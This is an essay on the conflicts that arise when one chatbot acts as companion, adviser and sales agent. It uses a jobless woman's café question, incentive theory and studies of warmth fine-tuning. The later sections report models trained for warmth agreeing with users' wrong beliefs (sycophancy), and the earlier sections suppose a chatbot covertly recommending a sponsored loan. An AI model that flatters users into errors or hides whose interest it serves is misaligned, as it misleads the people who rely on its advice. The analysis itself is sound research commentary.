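# Conflicting objectives when one AI system serves as companion, adviser and business agent

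## How one AI system came to fill three roles

Companies offer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for general use. People use them to draft letters and write software, and also turn to them when they feel lonely, have a rash or a debt, or want to buy something. Different people used to do this work, such as a friend, a doctor, an accountant or a broker, and a person usually knew which of them was talking. Now one chatbot does all of it, sometimes in a single conversation.

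Combining the three roles in one system can create two kinds of conflict. A user's own interests may conflict with each other, as when she wants comfort now but also needs an accurate answer that will hurt. They may also conflict with the interests of a company that earns money from what she does next.

### Three roles in one evening

Suppose a woman loses her job. That evening she writes to a chatbot about the meeting where she was told, and says she cannot face telling her husband. An hour later she asks whether to put her savings into the café she has wanted to open for years. Before bed, she asks the chatbot to find her a loan. She types all of this into the same window, and nothing on the screen marks the changes of subject.

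Her first messages call for the companion role, in which the system gives company, comfort and emotional support. A good answer helps her feel less alone with the news. In it, the system takes her account of the day seriously, does not rush her towards a plan, and makes the talk with her husband easier without replacing it. Facts, such as a forecast of the job market, matter less at this point.

Her question about the café puts the system in the adviser role, in which it helps a user make good decisions about health, money, law, career or relationships. A good answer now depends on facts and on her circumstances, such as how many months the household could live on those savings, what the lease would commit her to if the café closed within a year, and whether she has ever worked in a café. A good adviser can be gentle but has to tell her if the plan looks bad.

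The loan belongs to the business role, meaning commercial work, which takes two forms. The system can work for her by comparing lenders, explaining the interest and filling in the application. A good answer is then the cheapest suitable loan, or a warning that she should not borrow at all. The system can also try to make money from her for someone else. It may recommend a lender that pays for the placement, push a subscription, or prolong the conversation because longer use brings in revenue. For the lender, a good answer is one that leads to a signed contract. Both forms can produce the same recommendation, so she cannot tell which she has received unless she knows whose gain it was meant to serve.

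In May 2026 OpenAI began to let some paying users in the United States link their bank accounts to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people a month were already asking the chatbot about budgets, investments and financial plans. The company also wants users to be able to get a credit card recommendation, learn their odds of approval and submit the application, all inside ChatGPT, with partners such as the financial software firm Intuit.

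### Who has a hand in the answer

The woman is the user. The provider is the company that trains or runs the system and controls its behaviour, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude. An operator is a business that deploys a provider's model in its own product, such as a bank whose help window runs on a rented model. OpenAI's models reach more than two million businesses, according to CTV News, and some of these are operators. A sponsor is a third party that pays a provider or operator to show or recommend its products. Tens of thousands of businesses advertise in ChatGPT, in labelled spaces separate from the answers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

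None of these parties writes the answers by hand. Their influence enters at different stages of how an assistant gets its behaviour.

The provider begins with pretraining. It feeds an enormous body of text to a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. After each prediction, a procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Before any training as an assistant, the model can already continue almost any text, such as a letter of condolence, a medical leaflet or a sales pitch, because the training text contained all of these.

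Fine-tuning does that. The term means further training of an existing model on selected examples to change its behaviour, and here the examples are conversations in which an assistant answers the way the provider wants. Examples run out, though, so providers also train on judgments. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two answers to the same message and picks the better one. From many such choices the provider builds a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. A common method fits the scores to this rule:

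$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the judge should pick either answer half the time. If A scores two points higher, the judge should pick A about 88% of the time. The provider then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. An answer that consoles, advises and recommends a product gets a single score, and anything that swayed the judges can affect it, including a tone they enjoyed.

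Two further influences act after training, without changing the model's numbers. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from a provider or operator that the model reads before the user's messages. The bank in the example above could use it to restrict its help window to the bank's own loans, and a customer would normally not see the instruction. Memory is information that the system keeps from earlier conversations and supplies to the model in later ones. In ChatGPT's finance feature, a remark about a debt to one's parents can become what OpenAI calls a financial memory, which the system uses when the user next asks about money. With a general memory, what the woman wrote in distress on Tuesday could still affect the answer when she asks about lenders on Friday.

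### How users cross from one role to another

Chatbot makers have tended to sell their products for either companionship or work. Replika is a companion app whose users give their chatbot a name and a face and can choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. ChatGPT's marketing focuses more on work. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, tested how far users keep to that division. They surveyed about 200 people who used one of the two products for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 15 users of each.

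The survey participants, who were heavy users, ranked sixteen possible roles for their chatbot. The top role matched each product's marketing, with "assistant" first for ChatGPT and "friend" first for Replika. But "advisor" came third for ChatGPT and second for Replika, ahead of "therapist" and "partner". Replika users reported much more emotional trust, which the questionnaire measured with items such as a willingness to admit one's worst mistakes to the chatbot. The two groups had similar trust in their chatbot's competence, which included taking its advice about school and work, even though Replika is sold for company and ChatGPT for getting things done.

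In the interviews, about half of the Replika users also gave their companion practical work, such as help with writing or with learning a language. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend. About a third of the ChatGPT users had come to treat it as a confidant or counsellor. A 37-year-old man first asked it general medical questions after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and later also confided in it about what he was going through. Many other ChatGPT users resisted using it this way, some because they feared losing control. The interviewees were thirty volunteers who use chatbots for hours every week, so the interviews cannot show how common these habits are, but they do show that a product's label does little to limit the roles people give it.

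The father's route, from asking a practical question to confiding in the AI, may be typical. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) likens it to friendship between colleagues, who start on a shared task, mention something personal and find the exchange rewarding. The paper cites an analysis of Reddit's AI companion community, where many members had not set out to find a companion. That evidence comes from people who ended up in such a community, so it does not show how many users ask for help with a spreadsheet for years and never go further. The woman's evening is at least plausible on this account. Anthropic found that people who brought interpersonal questions to Claude were often in the middle of a transition such as a career move.

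Convenience probably explains much of why people use one system for all three roles. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a seven-country study of people's use of chatbots for emotional support, about 80% of users relied mainly on ChatGPT, and the benefits they rated highest were round-the-clock availability and low cost. They already had the tool on their phones. Habit then widens its use. Six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried and were sending 50% more messages a day, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Most of those added tasks may not be personal, but each gives people another reason to keep using the same system.

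The best record of roles within individual lives comes from *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which studied the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. The participants obtained their histories under European data protection law and donated them to the researchers, who used GPT-4o to classify ChatGPT's role in each exchange. It was an adviser in 47.6% of exchanges, an assistant carrying out instructions in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. In every month, more than 80% of participants used it as an adviser and more than 80% as an assistant. The share who used it as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. By then, fewer than 20% skipped each of the first two roles in a given month and a little over 30% skipped the third, so roughly 30% or more must have used it in all three roles within the same month.

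These figures are approximate, because the model's labels for the roles matched those of human annotators 72% of the time. "Assistant" covered emails, translation and job searches, so it overlaps only partly with the business role and does not measure selling. "Companion" was also a mixed category, of which 43% was role-play and 24% concerned mental health. The participants were committed users, each with at least 100 conversations.

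### How much use falls to each role

Advice is the largest of the three roles by some counts and a modest one by others, depending on how researchers define it. Karnam and colleagues included any exchange in which the user sought expertise or guidance from ChatGPT, from health to troubleshooting, and classified nearly half of exchanges as advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, which made up about 6%. Both figures can be right, because the café question would fit either definition but a question about how leases work would fit only the broader one.

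Commercial use is the hardest to measure. OpenAI sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, where "doing" means asking ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT this way at work as outside work. The data exclude company accounts, so they probably understate business use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). The three categories also don't correspond to the roles. A request to find a loan could count as asking or doing, and neither label would show whether the reply served the borrower or a lender.

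Emotional use is a small share of chatbot traffic. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and role-play another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, which draws on reports about both ChatGPT and Claude, puts the share at about 3% of interactions. The absolute numbers are large, although some commentators treat companionship as a fringe activity because of these percentages. In mid-2025, when ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% was more than 47 million. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, by OpenAI's count. If one in a hundred sought comfort from it in a given week, that would be more than ten million people.

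Emotional use looks more common when researchers count people instead of messages, because someone who writes fifty work messages and one unhappy one adds little to the emotional share of messages. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 64% used them very often for practical tasks, while 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support and 14% for role-play. The true shares may be lower, because the sample came from an online panel whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than the general public.

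The survey behind the 31% also put the companion and adviser roles into one answer, because its example of personal and emotional support was "talking through relationship problems, or asking for help with important decisions". The two roles would be hard to separate for the woman with the café too, who might tick that box for the whole evening up to the loan.

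## Where the objectives of the three roles conflict

Because training gives each answer a single score, comfort, good advice and revenue all have to fit into one number, even if nobody at the provider ever decides how much each should count. A weighted sum is the simplest way to write this down:

$$S = w_C C + w_A A + w_R R$$

Here $C$ is how much an answer comforts the user, $A$ is its quality as advice, and $R$ is the money it brings in for the provider, an operator or a sponsor. The weights $w_C$, $w_A$ and $w_R$, which add up to 1, set how much each goal counts.

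### The café question with numbers

The woman who lost her job asks whether to put her savings into a café. Suppose the system has three possible answers. It can call the plan brave and tell her to go ahead. It can give a kind but frank assessment that takes her bad week seriously and explains that her savings would cover the lease for only seven months. Or it can recommend a loan from a sponsor, so she can open the café and keep her savings. The scores in this table, out of ten, are made up.

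| Answer | Comfort | Advice | Revenue | Total with emphasis on comfort | Total with emphasis on advice | Total with emphasis on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 9 | 3 | 2 | **6.4** | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Kind but frank assessment | 6 | 9 | 1 | 5.6 | **6.8** | 3.6 |
| Sponsored loan | 5 | 2 | 9 | 5.2 | 4.0 | **6.8** |

Each total weights the emphasised goal at 0.6 and the other two at 0.2 each. When comfort is emphasised, for example, agreement gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4. Each answer scores highest under one of the weightings, although the system has the same information about cafés in all three cases. A system can therefore give a bad answer when a better one is available to it, and adding knowledge to the model would not necessarily fix this.

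Without revenue in the sum, the conflict is between two things the woman herself wants. Agreement then scores higher than the frank assessment only if comfort has more than two thirds of the weight. Sensible people could disagree about how much weight comfort should have. The system could ask her, since she might want reassurance tonight and the figures tomorrow.

The loan scores below both other answers on comfort and on advice, so no weighting of the woman's own interests would select it. It ranks first only when revenue also counts, and if comfort and advice share the remaining weight equally, revenue needs more than a third of the total. This is a conflict of interest, in which an adviser gains from an answer that is worse for the person advised. Asking the woman how she would like to balance her goals does not resolve it, because the gain goes to someone else.

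In practice the two kinds of conflict can be hard to tell apart, because agreeing with her may both please her and keep her subscribed. Suppose agreement therefore scored 8 on revenue instead of 2. It would then rank first whether the emphasis was on comfort (7.6) or on revenue (7.2, ahead of the loan's 6.8). Someone reading the conversation afterwards could not tell whether the system had agreed for the sake of her comfort or the company's income.

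A weighted sum also lets success on one goal make up for failure on another, so a large enough gain in revenue can offset very bad advice. A designer can prevent this by treating honesty as a constraint that every answer must meet before its scores count.

### Weights that depend on the role

A designer could also vary the weights by role, putting the most weight on comfort when the system acts as a companion and on advice when it acts as an adviser. People do something similar when they comfort a grieving friend and leave financial advice for later. But the system first has to identify which role it is in.

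It is difficult to know which norms apply to an assistant with no fixed job, as Manzini, Keeling and colleagues explain in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024). General-purpose AI is closer to a chief executive's assistant, who does whatever the job needs, than to a dental hygienist, whose narrow role has settled norms. In one of their examples, a young person learning to code with an AI tutor begins to disclose private matters in the hope of emotional support. The product is still a tutor, but the norms of tutoring no longer cover what the student is asking for.

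Some mistakes about the role do more harm than others. If the system emphasises comfort when the woman needs advice, it agrees with her, which scores 4.0 by the advice weights instead of a possible 6.8. If it emphasises advice when she wants company, it gives her the frank assessment, which scores 5.6 by the comfort weights instead of a possible 6.4. On these numbers, the system should agree with her only if it is at least 78% sure that she wants company. The percentage depends on invented scores, but the imbalance behind it is probably common in decisions about money and health, where losing a year's savings, for example, is worse than having a disappointing evening.

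Some messages call on two roles at once. If she writes at three in the morning that she cannot sleep and begs the system to tell her the café will be all right, she is asking for both comfort and a forecast. An answer that only comforts her misleads her about the café, and a page of figures may be more than she can take in. The kind but frank assessment is a good compromise, but it still gives up three points of comfort.

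Recognizing the role correctly, even every time, would not settle whose interest the system should put first. It can correctly classify a user's request for a loan as business and still not know whether to prioritize good advice for the user or revenue for a sponsor. The user's message doesn't settle this, but an operator may have already done so in the system prompt.

### When a company rewards what it can measure

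Providers cannot simply choose good weights for the three goals and train on them, because some goals are harder to observe than others. A thumbs-up, a return visit and a completed sale appear in a company's data within days. The quality of the café advice becomes clear in the woman's accounts after a year or more, and the provider may never learn of it.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in employee pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and drill the basic skills the tests cover.

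In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking. The employer sees only a test result, which equals $t_1$ plus random noise, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of $\alpha_1$ for each point. As long as the teacher does some of both kinds of work, the best bonus is:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

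$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the teacher's cost of further effort on the other, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises as the teacher does more of it. The teacher's dislike of risk is $r$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the test. The top line contains most of the argument. If the tasks do not interfere with each other, $C_{12}$ is zero and the employer can reward test results without reducing effort on the other task. If they compete for effort, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, because the bonus pulls effort out of unmeasured work. It can shrink to zero even when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

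In the simplest case, the two tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that the teacher's effort depends only on the total hours worked, not on how they are divided. The teacher then spends each additional hour on whichever task pays more, and will do both only if they pay equally. The employer cannot measure higher-order thinking, so it cannot pay a bonus for it. To get both tasks done, it must also pay no bonus for basic skills, which leaves a fixed salary. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Suppose a teacher is content to work forty hours and the employer wants them split evenly. On a salary, the teacher spends twenty hours on each task, but even a small bonus for test results would lead the teacher to spend all of that time on basic skills.

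For a chatbot, user ratings, retention and sales correspond to the test, and good advice corresponds to curiosity. The model predicts that strong rewards for approval or sales will lead the chatbot to neglect good advice wherever the two conflict. More precise ratings would not help, because they would still not measure whether the advice was good.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also modeled how an employer should group tasks into jobs. In the model, the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones, even if the two workers start out identical. A provider following this rule would train one system on completed sales and keep sales out of the rewards for the system that gives advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that the model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide up work, since a worker can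 often work faster on a single task by taking less care. Comfort and advice are similarly hard to separate, because much of the comfort lies in how the system words the advice.

An employer can also forbid a competing activity altogether. Many offices ban private phone calls, and a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of the day. The model implies that such bans should be strictest where the main work is hardest to measure, and that they may have to cover useful activities that take too much of the worker's attention. By this reasoning, the harder it is to check a chatbot's advice, the stronger the case for keeping sponsored recommendations out of it, even those that would help some users.

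Some evidence from real companies fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on electronics firms, which either employed their own salespeople or used independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold. The model can account for this, because a company that pays weaker commissions leaves its staff more reason to look after things like customer goodwill. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can more easily stop its own staff from selling other firms' products, which could explain the same finding, so it is only a weak test of the theory.

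The comparison with a trained model is weak in several places. A chatbot does not tire, earn a wage or dislike risk, so the costs in the formula have no direct counterpart. The conflict is instead over the content of the answer. A chatbot cannot call the same plan both sound and unsound in one reply, so training that makes one verdict more likely makes the other less likely. Gentle wording and correct arithmetic are compatible, however, and a provider may be able to train for both without much difficulty. The fixed salary also lacks a good equivalent, because a salaried teacher keeps teaching, whereas a model that gets no reward in training does not change. Advice can also be measured to some extent, since a provider can pay doctors or accountants to grade answers.

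The theory may describe a provider's staff better than its software, because staff, unlike software, have limited hours. If the company promotes them for growth in use, they have a reason to neglect whatever the company's statistics don't measure.

### What people expect of each role

Professions faced the problem of combined roles long before chatbots, and some wrote rules for it. Many psychologists in the United States work under the ethics code of the American Psychological Association. Standard 3.05 of the version that took effect in 2017 covers "multiple relationships", which mainly means that a psychologist has a professional role with someone and another role with the same person at the same time, such as therapist and business partner. The psychologist must not take on the second role if she could reasonably expect it to impair her objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or to risk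 exploitation or harm.

Under the same standard of the code, multiple relationships that carry no such risk "are not unethical". According to Stephen Behnke, a former director of the association's ethics office, the task force that finished revising the code in 2002 made this clear. A later draft, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps the test and the exception. It adds that multiple roles are more likely in some settings, such as work with families and communities, where psychologists should negotiate them with care. The revision was still a draft in August 2026, when its task force discussed it at the association's convention, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

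A separate standard on conflicts of interest, 3.06, requires psychologists to refuse a professional role when a financial or other interest could impair their judgment or expose the client to harm. So the code roughly separates conflicts between roles from conflicts with an outside interest, although both standards cover exploitation. Under Standard 3.07, when a third party requests the service, the psychologist should try to make clear from the start who the client is and how the information might be used. A chatbot that met this standard would tell the woman, before naming a lender, whether it was working for her or for the lender.

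The rule is hard to apply directly to AI providers. A psychologist applies the test to one client at a time and can change course if an unforeseen problem arises, whereas a provider sets one policy for millions of users, some of whom would be fine with a combination of roles that harms others. The code also binds psychologists, not software companies. It is a separate question whether providers have a comparable fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in the interest of people who depend on their judgment.

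Ordinary relationships have norms too, mostly unwritten. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by four functions a relationship may serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Care means giving help in response to need, without expecting a particular return. Transaction means keeping track of what each side gives and gets. People expect care from a friend and dislike it when a friend keeps track in this way, but they expect a customer and a seller to do so. Some of the same researchers had earlier found, with American participants, that such expectations predicted moral judgments of behaviour better than social closeness or genetic relatedness did.

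Their main illustration is a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss his personal life and suggests he look elsewhere for help. This would seem like a malfunction in a mental health app, but it might seem a reasonable, if disappointing, boundary for a maths tutor or a financial adviser. In the café case the companion and the financial adviser are the same system, so she could see the same refusal as a malfunction or as a reasonable boundary.

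Earp and colleagues also describe relationships with AI as layered, because the company behind the system shapes what it does. They compare this to a patient whose doctor's bills go to an insurer with its own interests, and to a child whose parents employ a nanny. The parents, however, love the child and would try to ease the child's distress if they had to dismiss the nanny. A provider has no such built-in concern for the user. Designers of companions therefore face a dilemma. If the system often reminds users of the commercial arrangement, they may feel hurt that their companion does not really care about them. If it rarely does, they may believe that it has their interests at heart and tell it more than they otherwise would. The woman with the café, for example, might tell it about her savings.

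Their framework describes what people expect, and they stress that it does not show whether those expectations are right. Manzini and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, try to set a moral minimum by proposing four values that a relationship between a user and an assistant should not violate: benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care. Benefit covers particular and often short-term effects on a person's well-being, while flourishing covers how her life develops over the longer term. Agreement about the café might benefit her that evening and still set back her flourishing. Autonomy requires, among other things, that people know the relevant facts before they consent. Offering a sponsored loan without disclosing the sponsorship fails that requirement.

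The four values rule out a companion that secretly serves a sponsor more clearly than they settle how frank a companion should be. Manzini and colleagues list exploitation of emotional dependence among the risks to avoid, and few people would openly defend it. But they do not rank benefit and flourishing against each other, and they leave people room to choose the kind of relationship they want. That may include a user's choice of comfort over accuracy on a bad night.

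### Friends and family doctors

One objection is that people combine these roles all the time, so a chatbot might manage it too. A good friend consoles you and also tells you that the café is a mistake. A family doctor calms a frightened patient, recommends a treatment and charges for the visit.

Earp and colleagues point out that teachers, therapists and carers all combine care with authority, and that a teacher sometimes overrides what a pupil wants now for the pupil's long-term good. In the training of psychologists, *Application of the American Psychological Association and Canadian Psychological Association ethics codes (2026)* treats dual roles as inherent in supervision and mentoring.

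In the multitask model, $C_{12}$ is negative if work on one task makes the other easier, and rewarding the measurable task then also helps the unmeasured one. A doctor who has comforted a patient for years may know which symptoms the patient plays down and whether she takes her tablets. Likewise, a chatbot that has been told about the lost job already has information relevant to the loan, which a separate loan tool would have to request.

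The objection therefore succeeds against a general rule that companions should not advise. Comfort and accuracy do sometimes conflict, but a friend can accept upsetting someone now for the sake of their longer-term good. A user could even arrange this in advance. Earp and colleagues suggest letting competent users authorise an AI to sometimes override their later wishes, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. While calm, the woman could tell the system to be frank about money however upset she later sounds.

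However, friends have some advantages that a chatbot may lack. A friend usually earns nothing from her answer. She will hear how the café turned out, perhaps for years, and can learn from her mistakes. Earp and colleagues note that an AI system has no self-interest and doesn't get tired of listening. But its provider does have interests, and controls how the system behaves.

The comparison gives much less support to adding sales. When someone starts selling insurance to her friends, they soon listen to her differently. The doctor's fee is easier to accept because it is the same whether she prescribes a drug or recommends rest. A commission on one particular drug would be harder to accept, as it is for any paid adviser. A chatbot's flat subscription resembles the doctor's fee, although the provider still gains when the user renews. A lender's payment for each signed loan resembles the commission.

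## How training for warmth affects the accuracy of advice

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether real models face the conflict assumed in the café example, where the most comforting answer was poor advice. They made five existing models warmer and compared their mistakes before and after. The warm versions made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or already believed a wrong answer. Other researchers dispute how much of this comes from warmth itself. There is also evidence that a model can become more agreeable without retraining, because of what it has been told earlier.

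### Making five models warmer

Warmth here means how much a reply leads users to infer good intent, friendliness and care. For training examples, Ibrahim and colleagues used ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They drew equally on several kinds of exchange, such as factual questions, technical help, advice and refusals, to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. To teach the models a new style without teaching them anything false, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite each reply as if the user's closest and most supportive friend were speaking. They told it to offer reassurance, validate feelings and use a relaxed "we", but to keep every fact unchanged. As a check, they compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

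The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama (8B and 70B), Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on these conversations. To measure warmth, they used a small language model to estimate how much more likely a reply was to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

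The test questions came from four existing sets with known answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and Disinfo covers conspiracy theories. MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that "a 15-year-old boy" became, for example, the user's brother. They took 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has only 125. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Its marks matched those of two human markers on 90% and 86% of a sample.

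Each question appeared in 18 versions. Some added a sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot, or how much depended on the answer. A sad user might say, "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Half of the versions also included a wrong belief, such as a user asking for the capital of France and saying they think it is London.

### How much accuracy fell

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the question set. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average rise of 7.43 points. Relative to each set's original error rate, errors rose by about 60%.

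The accuracy gap between warm and original models widened to 8.87 points when users made emotional statements, mostly because of sadness. The gap was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. It narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the chatbot and barely changed, at 7.42 points, when they said what was at stake.

The warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Agreeing with a user's wrong belief is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or merits support. The researchers asked each model the same questions with and without the belief, so they could distinguish agreement with the user from ignorance.

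Some of the warm answers were strange. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, the version of GPT-4o trained for warmth thanked the user for feeling comfortable enough to share, named the Second World War, and then mentioned the significant American role in it.

### Where the range of 10 to 30 points comes from

The summary of the Nature paper gives a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes results for each model that help explain the difference. This table shows how much higher each warm model's error rate was than its original's, in percentage points, across all four question sets combined.

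| Model | Plain question | Wrong belief | Sadness | Sadness and wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

In the last column, four of the five models lost between 10 and 28 points. The published range therefore describes answers to a sad and mistaken user much better than answers to an ordinary question. GPT-4o, initially the most accurate of the five, lost only about 2 to 8 points across the conditions.

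The average for sadness also combines opposite effects. Sadness widened the gap for both Llama models and Qwen, but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. A woman who mentions losing her job before asking about a lease would be much more likely to get a wrong answer from some warm models than from others. Llama-8B is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on standard tests, because its warm version looked as good as the original on plain questions.

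### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-8B was an exception, losing 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general loss of knowledge or of safety training is an unlikely explanation.

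Reply length explains little of the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But when the researchers accounted for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 percentage points.

In the most important check, they fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models did significantly better than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons, so the conversations and the training procedure alone probably don't explain why the warm models got worse. However, the cold rewriting also changed the style of the replies. Its instructions called for clear and efficient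 delivery of information, and practice at that might make up for some damage from fine-tuning.

Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt of the original three models, without fine-tuning them. Accuracy again tended to fall, but less than after fine-tuning and not consistently. In the earlier version of the study, which tested two of the models this way, Qwen-32B lost about 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama-70B gained more than 4 points on plain questions but lost nearly 4 when the user was both sad and mistaken. An instruction to be warm can therefore reduce accuracy without fine-tuning, but it does not always do so.

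### A dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing control, which was models fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT's replies unchanged. They compared these with models trained on warm versions of the same replies. They used 15,870 conversations and three small models of around eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

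Models trained on the unchanged replies also became less accurate. The DeepSeek model lost 27 points on school maths and 14 on TriviaQA. Across TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the three models averaged 65.7% correct before fine-tuning, 59.3% after training on the unchanged replies and 59.8% after training on the warm ones. Fine-tuning therefore lowered accuracy on these questions by about six points, and making the replies warm did not lower it further. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

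This is a serious objection to the 7.43-point figure, some of which may be due to fine-tuning on ill-suited data, but it is a less convincing explanation for the results with sad and mistaken users. Shi and colleagues did not test the unchanged-tone models on questions that combined sadness with a wrong belief, where the warm Llama-8B's loss rose from almost nothing to 15 points. Their separate sycophancy test can't show whether the data caused this, because the models sided with the user more than 90% of the time even before the training. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT also doesn't damage every model, since the cold versions of Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their originals. The missing experiment would train larger models on the unchanged replies and then test them with the sad and mistaken users.

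### Attempts to keep both

Shi and colleagues found that the choice of training data can reduce the conflict between warmth and accuracy, so the conflict is not inevitable. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely and fine-tuned the same three models on two versions of it. One version was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for maths, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, warm for emotional support, and firm for examples designed to tempt a model into agreeing.

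The uniformly warm models and those that matched their tone to the task both lost much less accuracy than the models trained on ShareGPT. Uniform warmth left Llama's scores on TruthfulQA and MedQA unchanged. Matching the tone to the task helped most on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, where all three models did better than their uniformly warm counterparts (42% against 27% for Llama). But the uniformly warm models did as well or better on TruthfulQA and MedQA, and automated raters nearly always judged them more empathetic.

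Shi and colleagues assigned a tone to each source of training examples, so a maths set was always direct and a counselling set always warm. This leaves a gap for the woman with the café, because her frightened question about a lease fits both categories.

Instructions can also help, at least in some models. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to be warm in every reply, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got its highest TriviaQA score. Little can be generalised from this, because the same blanket instruction to be warm raised Llama-8B's maths score from 39% to 65% and halved its medical reasoning score.

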